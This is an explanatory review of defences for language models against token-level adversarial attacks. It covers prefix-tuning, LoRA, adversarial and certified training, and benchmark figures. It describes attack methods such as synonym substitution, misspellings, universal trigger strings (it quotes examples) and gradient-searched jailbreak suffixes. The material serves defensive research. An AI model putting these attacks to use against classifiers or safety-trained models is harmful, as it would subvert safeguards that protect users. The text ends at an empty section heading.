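# Defending pretrained language models against token-level text attacks: what prefix methods and adversarial training achieve and cost

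## Token-level attacks, frozen models and how a defence is measured

A token-level attack changes a few words, characters or tokens of an input so that a language model gives the wrong answer. The altered text usually still means the same thing to a person, as when a favourable film review is missing two letters. Such attacks work against chat assistants, sentiment classifiers, news categorisers and filters for abusive comments. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail. It can take many times longer than ordinary training and, in its usual form, changes every weight in the model. Other defences leave the pretrained model unchanged, or nearly so, and train a small set of numbers instead.

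### Language models and cheap ways to adapt them

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokeniser splits it into tokens (whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed list. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the tests below, has a list of about 50,000 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it inside the model. The embeddings pass through a series of layers (24 in the medium-sized GPT-2). At each layer, the model computes a new vector, called an activation, for every position in the text, using the activations at other positions. GPT-2 uses only those further left. The model then uses the last layer's activation to assign a probability to every token that might come next.

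Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, by having it predict words in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the weights further on labelled examples of one task. This works well, but each task produces a full modified copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one such copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up 350GB.

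Parameter-efficient fine-tuning avoids the copies. In the general form that *Adapters* (2023) gives, the pretrained weights $\Theta$ stay frozen and training on a dataset $D$ adjusts only a small set $\Phi$ to lower the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are:

$$\Phi^* = \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\})$$

The methods differ in where they put $\Phi$. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put it in front of the input. They add a few positions before the text, and at those positions the activations are free numbers which training chooses:

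$$h_i = \begin{cases} P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position} \\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i, h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the stack of activations at position $i$ across all layers, $z_i$ is the token there, $P_\theta$ is the table of trained prefix values and $\mathrm{LM}_\phi$ is the frozen model. Activations at later positions depend on those to their left, so the prefix influences everything after it, as an instruction at the start of a prompt would. The prefix need not correspond to real words. Li and Liang found that training the table directly was unstable, so during training they generate it from a smaller table through a feedforward network, which they then discard.

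Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, used prefix-tuning to turn GPT-2 into a classifier. The input is the text, followed by a fixed question (for film reviews, whether the review is negative or positive) and an answer marker. The token the model predicts next is the label. The prefix has ten positions, and each of the model's 24 layers holds two vectors of 1,024 numbers per position. That makes 491,520 numbers, which take up just under 2MB, compared with 725MB for the model.

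Hu and colleagues' own method, LoRA, replaces a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$. $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and the dimension they share, the rank, is small. With a rank of 4, adapting one of GPT-3's 12,288 by 12,288 attention matrices means training about 98,000 numbers while 151 million stay frozen. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

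*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) proposes adding two small new layers, called adapters, to each existing layer of a model. An adapter compresses its input into far fewer numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds it to the input. Adapters have to run in sequence with the other layers, which slows the model. On the medium GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 2 to 3% for a batch of 32 long inputs, but 21 to 30% for a single short input.

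*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the network's bias terms (the constants it adds after each matrix multiplication) and its final classification layer, without inserting anything into the network. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this averaged 82.4, compared with 78.5 when training an equally large random selection of weights instead of the bias terms.

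All four methods perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning on unaltered text. The table gives figures from the papers that introduced the methods. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary.

| Method | Model and test | Parameters trained | Score | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-tuning | BART large, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.1% | 35.05 | 37.25 |
| LoRA | RoBERTa base, GLUE average | 0.2% | 87.2 | 86.4 |
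| Adapters | BERT large, GLUE test sets | 3.6% | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Bias terms only | BERT large, GLUE validation sets | 0.08% | 84.2 | 84.1 |

The prefix matched full fine-tuning at describing data tables in words but did worst at summarization. Bias-only training tends to fall behind full fine-tuning as the training set grows. All of these results were measured without an attacker.

### The attacks

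Tests on classifiers often use three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. AG's News contains news items on four topics. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, which the model classifies by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Yang and Liu's prefix-tuned GPT-2 correctly classified the SST-2 sentence "One from the heart" as positive, but classified "One from te hart" as negative. The misspellings come from TextBugger, an attack that alters both characters and whole words. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes five small edits, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". In the white-box setting, where the attacker has the model's weights, TextBugger ranks the words by how strongly each affects the model's confidence in the correct label. It then works down the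 ranking, tries all five edits on each word and keeps the one that lowers that confidence most. It stops when the label flips, and fails if the text becomes too different from the original. In the black-box setting, where the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, it ranks the words by querying the model. Misspelling is effective because the altered word is no longer in the model's vocabulary. Older classifiers treat it as unknown, while a tokeniser like GPT-2's breaks it into fragments whose embeddings may have little to do with the original word.

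Word substitution leaves the spelling alone and swaps words for near-synonyms until the prediction flips. The version in many of the tests is PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word it looks up synonyms in the lexical database WordNet and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the true label; call that drop $\Delta P_i^*$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop when an unknown token takes the word's place. The score

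$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

sets the order, and the algorithm makes the substitutions one at a time, never taking one back, until the label changes. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

On long film reviews, PWWS cut one recurrent network's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% while replacing 3.38% of the words. The attack was less effective on news items, where accuracy stayed above 56% even though 17 to 19% of the words were replaced. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, changing "funny" to "laughable" turned a confident positive prediction into a negative one. But "laughable" can also mean "ridiculous", so some of the errors attributed to the model may come from synonym substitutions that changed the text's meaning.

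VIPER, introduced by Eger, Şahin and colleagues in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), gives each character a set probability of being replaced by one of up to 20 look-alikes, such as an accented letter. The attack is blind, meaning that it doesn't use any information from the model to choose changes that cause errors. Even with a replacement probability of 80%, six human annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

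SCPN is not a token-level attack, although it often appears in the same results tables. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) describes it as a neural network that rewrites the whole sentence in a different syntactic form. A defence fitted to altered tokens may not help against that. The strength of the attack called SCPN also varies between papers. Yang and Liu list it as blind, whereas *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) reports trying paraphrases from ten templates on the victim model and keeping the most damaging.

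All of these attacks work on one input at a time. A universal trigger is a single short token string that causes errors in front of many different inputs. Yang and Liu's example is "lifts mates who". Their model correctly labels "it's just filler" negative; with the three words in front, it answers positive. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, define the search for such a string $t$ as

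$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the label the attacker wants and $x$ ranges over inputs from the dataset. Their trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" took a sentiment classifier from 86.2% to 29.1% on positive reviews. Strings like this are gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics can catch them, which is why its own search looks for natural-sounding ones. A trigger has an odd kinship with a trained prefix, since both are optimised material in front of the input. The attacker has to pick real tokens, while the prefix can take any values.

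Results also depend on the data used to find the trigger. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on development data and then measured the damage on separate test data. Yang and Liu searched for one three-token trigger per class on the test set itself, which favours the attacker.

An adversarial suffix is an optimised token string at the end of the input, and its best-known targets are chat models. The attacker's aim is a jailbreak, which Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes as a prompt designed to elicit objectionable content. Mathematically the problem is close to the trigger problem. Given a request $x$, the attacker looks for a string $s$ of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$ that minimises

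$$\min_{s \in V^k} L(\tilde{y}, f(x; s))$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is now a reply that the developers trained the model to refuse. With 50,000 tokens and 20 places there are about $10^{94}$ candidates, so trying them all is out of the question. The best-known search method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), depends on the model's gradients and therefore on white-box access.

### Adversarial training and its inner loop

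Adversarial training puts attacker and defender into one formula. In the version that Yang and Liu applied to prefixes, the attacker adds a perturbation $r$ to the embeddings of the text and the defender trains the parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(y \mid \mathrm{emb}(x) + r; \theta) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the worst loss within distance $\epsilon$ of the true input, and the outer minimum chooses $\theta$ to make that loss as small as possible. In adversarial fine-tuning, $\theta$ is all of the model's weights. In parameter-efficient variants, it is a smaller set of parameters, such as a prefix or LoRA matrices. Embeddings are continuous, so the attacker can follow a gradient instead of searching through synonyms. Yang and Liu found that training on real PWWS attacks was even slower than training on perturbed embeddings.

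The usual way to approximate the maximum is projected gradient descent, here run uphill. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, each step is

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left[ r + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \right]$$

Each step moves $r$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If this takes $r$ outside the ball of radius $\epsilon$, the step then shrinks $r$ back to the ball's surface. Yang and Liu used $\epsilon = 5$, $\alpha = 1.25$ and ten steps.

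In a toy case with the same settings, an embedding has only two numbers, $(-1.2, -1.6)$, and the classifier's score is $-0.6$ times the first plus $-0.8$ times the second. The score is 2, which is above zero, so the classifier predicts "positive", the correct label. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, is 0.13.

The loss rises fastest in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. After one step, $r = (0.75, 1.00)$, the score is 0.75 and the loss is 0.39. After two steps, the score is $-0.5$ and the predicted label has flipped. After four steps, $r = (3, 4)$, which has length exactly 5, and the loss is 3.05. A fifth step moves $r$ to $(3.75, 5.00)$, which has length 6.25, so the projection multiplies it by $5/6.25 = 0.8$ and returns it to $(3, 4)$. The last six steps therefore don't change $r$ in this example. In a real network, the gradient changes direction from point to point, so the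 later steps can move $r$ along the surface of the ball to points with higher loss. Training then updates $\theta$ so that the model predicts "positive" at the perturbed point as well.

The perturbed point is rarely the embedding of a real token, so the model trains against inputs that no attacker could type. The perturbation $r$ also only shifts the embeddings of existing tokens, while triggers and suffixes insert new ones.

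Most of the added training time goes into computing $g$, which takes a forward pass through the model to find the loss and then a backward pass, layer by layer, to find how the loss depends on the embeddings. Each inner step starts from a new point and needs a new gradient, so each requires its own forward and backward pass, and the steps must run one after another. With ten inner steps and one parameter update, each batch takes eleven forward and backward passes, where ordinary training takes one of each. Yang and Liu's measured times for prefix-tuning fit this estimate on two datasets. An epoch (one run through the training data) went from 19.7 to 223.0 minutes on AG's News and from 55.4 to 641.1 on SNLI, both a little over eleven times as long. On the much smaller SST-2, the factor was only 4.8.

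Freezing the model does not remove this computation, because the gradient still has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the embeddings. It only avoids computing gradients for the weights. Li and Liang found that this reduced ordinary training time from roughly 0.3 hours per epoch to 0.2.

### Measures and costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. With Yang and Liu's undefended prefix, the model correctly classified 1,684 of the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2, a clean accuracy of 92.48%. Under the PWWS attack, it correctly classified 303, or 16.64%.

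Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the wrong or harmful output. If the attacker skips sentences the model already gets wrong, 1,381 of the 1,684 attempts here succeeded, or 82.0%. This rate differs from the error rate under attack, which also counts the skipped sentences, and the difference is larger for weaker classifiers. On SNLI, the same method had an accuracy of 72.48% on clean text and 25.51% under PWWS, so the attack changed 64.8% of the correct answers to wrong ones, while the model got 74.5% of all answers wrong.

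Accuracy under attack can also fall far below chance (50% on SST-2, 33% on SNLI and 25% on AG's News), because the attack searches for inputs that the model misclassifies.

Chat models' replies have no label to compare with, so a judge has to decide whether each reply was harmful. Robey compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. A judge's false positives and false negatives affect any success rate based on its decisions, so two papers that use different judges can report different rates for the same replies.

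The methods differ in the storage, training time and inference time they require. Methods that train few parameters need far less storage than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred LoRA versions of GPT-3 take about 354GB, including the shared model, against 35TB for a hundred full copies. The advantage in training time is less clear, because a prefix can need many more epochs. On SST-2, Yang and Liu trained their prefix for 100 epochs and the fully fine-tuned model for 9. A fixed prefix or merged LoRA matrices hardly change inference time. A test-time prefix increases it, because the system optimises an extra prefix for each incoming batch, running forward and backward passes while the user waits.

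### Transferred and adaptive attacks

Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy against a determined attacker, and how tight the bound is depends on which system the attack was built against.

A transferred attack is one built against one model and then tried on another, such as the defended version. This allows a comparison to use the same altered texts for every defence. Such attacks are sometimes very effective. Wallace and colleagues used two SNLI models to find the trigger word "nobody", which then cut the accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50% on sentence pairs where the second follows from the first. A failed transfer proves much less than a successful one, because the altered texts exploit the first model's weaknesses and the second may resist them only because its weaknesses are different.

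An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and run against the complete defended system. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker can have all the model's weights and still ignore the defence around it. Eger and colleagues protected classifiers with character representations made from images of the letters. They say they chose not to draw the attack's look-alike characters from the same image space because they thought that scenario very unrealistic. That is a reasonable assumption about someone posting abuse on a forum, but the results do not show how well the defence withstands an attacker who has read the paper. Li and colleagues take a stricter view, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

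The choice matters most for a defence that computes something new at test time, such as a second prefix for each batch, because an attacker who alters the texts beforehand cannot account for that computation.

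## Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model

Adversarial fine-tuning of all the weights is the robustness baseline that a prefix or LoRA matrices have to match. The attack used in training can either perturb the embeddings or replace words with synonyms.

### Perturbing the embeddings

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, credit Miyato and colleagues with bringing adversarial training to text. Miyato's 2017 method takes a single step. With $g$ for the gradient, as before, the perturbation is

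$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and the model trains on the clean text and the perturbed version together. That takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, about twice the work of ordinary training. A single step relies on the loss rising in a roughly straight line, which becomes less accurate as $\epsilon$ grows. Projected gradient descent with $K$ steps finds more damaging points and takes $K + 1$ passes each way.

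FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, saves some of this work. The backward pass that finds the gradient for the embeddings can also deliver the gradient for the weights, which projected gradient descent throws away at every step but the last. FreeLB keeps it and updates the weights once, with the average over all the points that the search visited:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \nabla_\theta L(y \mid \mathrm{emb}(x) + r_k; \theta)$$

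Here $\tau$ is the learning rate. $K$ steps now require $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes, and the model is trained on mildly perturbed points as well as the worst one.

SMART, from Jiang and colleagues in the same year, changes what the attacker maximises. The perturbation no longer aims at a wrong label. It aims to move the model's prediction as far as possible from its own prediction on the clean text. Dong and colleagues use a loss of this general kind:

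$$-\log q(y \mid x) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

In this formula, $q$ is the model's probability for each label, $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term trains the model to answer correctly on clean text, and the second trains it to give the same answer to both versions. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. SMART also penalizes large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next.

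Dong and colleagues limit the attacker to mixtures of synonyms to keep the perturbations closer to real words. If "film" has the synonyms "movie" and "picture", the altered embedding must be a weighted average of the three words' embeddings, and the attacker uses gradient steps to choose the weights. The attacker still searches a continuous space, but one bounded by the embeddings of the words a substitution attack could use.

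### Training on real substitutions

The way to use real substitutions with the least compute is to generate them before training. The defender runs an attack against the ordinary model, adds the altered texts to the training set with their correct labels, and trains as usual. Each step takes the same compute as before, although an epoch has more examples. The weakness is that the altered texts exploit the old model's mistakes, while a fresh attack on the newly trained model searches for new ones.

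Generating substitutions during training against the current model avoids this problem but takes much longer. For a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, PWWS runs 120 forward passes before making the first substitution. In Yang and Liu's prefix-tuning experiments on SST-2, an epoch took 3.7 GPU minutes with ordinary training, 17.7 with ten-step embedding perturbations and 82.5 with PWWS. The ratios should be broadly similar for full fine-tuning, since the attack runs the whole model in either case.

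| Training method | Work per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| One-step perturbation plus clean text | 2 of each |
| Projected gradient descent, $K$ steps | $K + 1$ of each |
| FreeLB, $K$ steps | $K$ of each |
| KL-based loss, $K$ steps | about $K + 2$ of each |
| Substitutions made beforehand | 1 of each, with more batches per epoch |
| PWWS on the fly | 1 of each, plus a forward pass per word and per candidate synonym |

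### The result on GPT-2

In the comparison that matters most for the lighter methods, Yang and Liu fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 medium on SST-2, once normally for nine epochs and once adversarially for three. The adversarial run used the same ten-step embedding perturbations as their prefix training. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | SCPN | TextBugger | Universal trigger |
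|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 30.15 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Adversarial | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 48.27 | 44.59 | 14.17 |

Adversarial fine-tuning changed clean accuracy by only one sentence out of 1,821. Accuracy under PWWS almost doubled, and it also rose under attacks that use misspellings, look-alike characters and paraphrases, none of which appeared in training. An adversarially trained prefix was less effective than fine-tuning the whole model against all four attacks that alter the sentence itself.

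The exception is universal triggers, against which the defended model's accuracy was 14.17%, compared with 23.89% for the undefended model. Yang and Liu suggest this is because the training perturbations resemble attacks within the sentence.

Yang and Liu don't report training time for these runs. Three adversarial epochs with ten inner steps require as many passes as 33 ordinary epochs, while ordinary fine-tuning used nine. The gap would have been larger without early stopping. Each task also takes 725MB of storage, which is still needed after training ends.

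This result covers one dataset and one form of adversarial training, and Yang and Liu say they did not aim to set a record. It is still the fairest baseline for the prefix methods because the model, data and attacks are the same.

### Certified training

Certified training aims to guarantee that no combination of allowed substitutions can change the predicted label, which testing with a particular attack cannot do. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained the first models with such a guarantee for a large family of substitutions. They allowed each word up to eight replacements, taken from its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. The median review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews that can run to hundreds of words, then has $10^{31}$ variants, too many to check one by one.

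Their method, interval bound propagation, checks a simpler region that contains all the variants. For each word, it draws the smallest box around the embeddings of the word and its replacements. It then works out, layer by layer, the range of values that every activation could take. If a layer computes $a^\top z + b$ and $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the result lies within $\rho$ of $\mu$, where

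$$\mu = a^\top \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad \rho = |a|^\top \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

The last layer gives an upper limit on the loss. If even that limit corresponds to a correct answer, the model is guaranteed to classify every variant correctly.

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how the method works and where it loses precision. Its score is $-0.6$ times the first number of the embedding plus $-0.8$ times the second, and a score above zero means "positive". Suppose a word sits at $(-1.2, -1.6)$ and has two allowed synonyms, at $(-0.2, -2.0)$ and $(-2.0, 0.2)$. The three scores are 2.00, 1.72 and 1.04, so no substitution changes the label. The box runs from $-2.0$ to $-0.2$ in the first number and from $-2.0$ to $0.2$ in the second. The formula gives $\mu = 1.38$ and $\rho = 1.42$, so the lowest score in the box is $-0.04$. This minimum is at the corner $(-0.2, 0.2)$, where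 there is no word, so the method cannot certify the prediction even though it is robust.

Certified training changes the model until such corners are safe too. Jia and colleagues minimised

$$(1 - \kappa) \, L + \kappa \, L^{\text{up}}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $L^{\text{up}}$ is the upper limit and $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1. They started with tiny boxes and enlarged them during training; using full-size boxes from the start lost five points of certified accuracy. They also trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the development examples. An epoch took two to four times as long as ordinary training, which is less than ten-step perturbation needs.

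They tested the models on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and combines the most damaging ones. The accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network, a small model built on fixed word vectors, fell to 7.9%. Adding four randomly altered copies of each review to the training set raised this to 35.2%. Certified training raised it to 75.0% and guaranteed that no attack limited to the allowed substitutions, even one with full knowledge of the model, could push accuracy on this sample below 74.2%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

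Certified training lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. On SNLI, where sentences are short and the attacker has fewer words to change, it lowered a different small model's accuracy from 83% to 79%. The certified IMDB model classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, below the ordinary model's 89% on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

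Part of the loss may be unavoidable with synonym lists like these. Jia and colleagues considered giving all interchangeable words the same embedding, which would make substitutions harmless. But synonyms of synonyms would then have to share an embedding too, and 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) directly compares certified training with training on perturbed embeddings. On IMDB, using a convolutional network that reached 89.7% clean accuracy with ordinary training, certified training with interval bounds gave 81.7% on clean text and 75.9% under PWWS. Training on mixtures of synonyms gave 84.8% and 74.0%. The certified model was therefore about three points less accurate on clean text and two points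 more accurate under attack, and it also had the guarantee. The toy example suggests that the difference arises because training on perturbed embeddings only has to handle the mixtures its search finds, while certified training also has to handle the empty corners of the box, and this excess grows as the bounds pass through more layers.

### When robustness costs clean accuracy

Adversarial training without a certificate can reduce clean accuracy even more than certified training does. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models that read text in both directions, against mixtures of synonyms. On IMDB, RoBERTa's accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 42.1% to 70.3%, while its clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.1%. On SNLI, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 43.4% to 82.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 4.2 points. As with certified training,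 the loss was larger on long reviews, where the attacker has more words to change.

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the damage to forgetting. Adversarial fine-tuning takes more iterations than ordinary fine-tuning, and the altered inputs are unlike anything in the pretraining text, so the weights move far from their pretrained values. In their measurements on IMDB, this distance kept growing during training and was larger when they emphasized robustness more.

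Their remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model alongside the one in training. The frozen model turns the original text $x_i$ into a feature vector $t_i$, and the model in training turns the altered text into $\hat{s}_i$. An extra loss rewards the second model if one can pick out the matching $t_i$ from those of $N$ texts with the same label:

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(\hat{s}_i, t_j)}}$$

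where $f$ is a learned measure of similarity. To do well, the new model has to preserve details that distinguish one positive review from another, which the label alone would let it discard. Comparing only texts with the same label matters because comparisons across the whole batch also push texts with the same label apart across the entire space, which interferes with sorting them into classes. On BERT and IMDB, the restricted version scored 77.2% under the genetic attack and the unrestricted one 76.1%.

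RIFT improved accuracy under the genetic attack by 0.9 to 3.2 points across the two models and two datasets. Its effect on clean accuracy is harder to judge because two tables give different baselines for BERT on IMDB. Clean accuracy was 78.3% with RIFT, but the figure without it is 74.6% in one table and 78.1% in the other. The higher baseline is more plausible, because 74.6% is below the 74.8% that the model without RIFT scored under attack. With the higher baseline, RIFT improved clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Either way, the model remained about 15 points below ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 93.1%. Training took about 10 GPU hours on IMDB and 40 on SNLI.

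Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, found that clean accuracy fell much less when they trained BERT on substitutions made beforehand with TextFooler, an attack that takes its synonyms from word vectors. It fell by 0.2 points on IMDB and by 1.7 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from varied sources. The gain in robustness was also smaller, with accuracy on IMDB under a fresh TextFooler attack rising from 12.4% to 34.2%.

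The same trade appears across the experiments. All figures in the table are percentages, before and after robust training.

| Source | Training | Model and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Interval bounds | Convolutional, IMDB | 89 → 81 | 7.9 → 75.0 (genetic) |
| Dong and colleagues | Synonym mixtures | RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9 → 80.1 | 42.1 → 70.3 (genetic) |
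| Dong and colleagues | Synonym mixtures | RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3 → 87.1 | 43.4 → 82.6 (genetic) |
| Bao and colleagues | Substitutions made beforehand | BERT, IMDB | 92.4 → 92.2 | 12.4 → 34.2 (TextFooler) |
| Bouri and Saoud | FreeLB | BERT, IMDB | 92.1 → 93.0 | 10.3 → 29.0 (TextFooler) |
| Yang and Liu | Ten-step perturbation | GPT-2, SST-2 | 93.68 → 93.63 | 24.77 → 48.38 (PWWS) |

The methods that barely reduced clean accuracy left the model wrong on more than half of the attacked inputs. Those that reached at least 70% accuracy under attack lost between four and fifteen points of clean accuracy. A model can therefore gain moderate robustness without losing clean accuracy, which FreeLB even improved slightly.

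The rows are not strictly comparable, because the attacks differ in strength. In Jia et al. and Dong et al., the attacker used the same synonym lists as training. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison on BERT, TextFooler ran with its default settings, and training on synonym mixtures reached only 19.4%. Some of the apparent advantage of the compute-intensive methods may therefore come from training on the same synonyms the attacker uses.

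Bao and colleagues' defence, ADFAR, is designed to avoid the trade-off by treating suspicious inputs differently. They add a detector for attacked texts to BERT. Normal texts go straight to the classifier. The system replaces about 30% of the words in suspicious texts with randomly chosen synonyms, preferring common words, and then classifies the result. Attacks tend to introduce rare synonyms, so this often undoes the damage. The random choice also makes the model's predictions vary from one query to the next, which disrupts attacks that test one word at a time.

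On IMDB, ADFAR scored 92.8% on clean text and 89.2% under TextFooler, and increased inference time by only 15%. Although the paper's title includes "without performance sacrifice", clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on SST-2 and 1.4 on MNLI. The adversarial training contributes less than the randomisation. On a smaller set of film reviews, adversarial training alone raised accuracy under attack from 16.9% to 34.6%, and also randomising every input raised it to 72.8%. Adding the detector lowered it to 66.0% but raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

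Bao and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the detector, or one that repeats each query to average out the randomness. Such defences warrant caution. SAFER, an earlier method that averages predictions over random synonym substitutions, scored 88.1% in Bao and colleagues' test with BERT, IMDB and TextFooler, while Bouri and Saoud list it at 9.5% for the same model, dataset and attack. Neither paper explains the difference, but results against a randomised model depend heavily on whether the attack queries the complete system or only the classifier inside it.

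### Results from 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud report a method that seems to avoid the trade-off. They compute a matrix $M$ whose entries bound how strongly each input number can affect each output number. If the input changes by $\delta$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j|$. Training adds the sum of the entries of $M$ to the loss, so the model learns to react less to any small change without being attacked during training. On an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, an epoch took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes for interval bounds.

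On the convolutional network for IMDB, this gave 90.2% accuracy on clean text, slightly better than ordinary training, and 76.3% under PWWS. With BERT it gave 92.1% on clean text and 90.6% on 500 reviews attacked by TextFooler. These results are much better than any in the table above, but they are not certified. Bouri and Saoud call 84.3% on IMDB certified accuracy, although their results list it as the accuracy under one search attack, and the same networks scored about 77% under two others. The formulas cover convolutional, recurrent and state-space layers but not BERT's attention layers, so the limit on sensitivity does not extend through the pretrained model. Testing the BERT version with a stronger search attack would show how much of its 90.6% accuracy reflects real robustness.

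*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts instead of labelling them. These include retrievers and rerankers, which find relevant passages for a search query, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a bad reply until it outscores a good one. The attacker can try unusually many edits, up to 512 rounds with 256 candidates in each.

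The combined training used one-step embedding perturbations, gradient-guided token swaps, simple misspellings and inserted text. Average scores on clean inputs rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, but fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. The training reduced the success rate of gradient-guided token swaps against the reward model from 95.3% to 64.7%. The retriever gained less, since the same attack still succeeded every time, although it needed 24 swaps on average instead of 16. Training took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for the retriever and 40 hours on four for the reranker.

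Tamber and colleagues found no drop in performance on clean text partly because of how they chose the strength of adversarial training. Their main results use the settings with the lowest loss on clean text, whereas Dong and colleagues chose the settings with the highest accuracy under attack. When Tamber and colleagues trained the reward model more strongly, its loss on clean text rose above that of the undefended model. Much of the disagreement about whether robustness reduces accuracy comes from researchers choosing different points on the same trade-off.

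Tamber and colleagues also found that smaller attack budgets made a defended retriever look much more robust than it was. PWWS never reverses a substitution, so a more persistent attack would probably push the adversarially fine-tuned GPT-2 below 48.38%.

One-step embedding perturbation also gave little protection against inserted text. The rate at which an inserted, unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score fell only from 31.2% to 28.2% for the retriever and from 21.1% to 20.1% for the reranker. Training on inserted sentences cut the rates to 10.2% and 0.2%, with no loss of clean performance. These sentences were random rather than optimised, so they are a milder test than universal triggers. But the results suggest that GPT-2 failed against triggers because its training perturbations did not include insertions, and that fine-tuning on inserted tokens might fix at least part of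 the problem.

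## Adversarial training of a prefix alone

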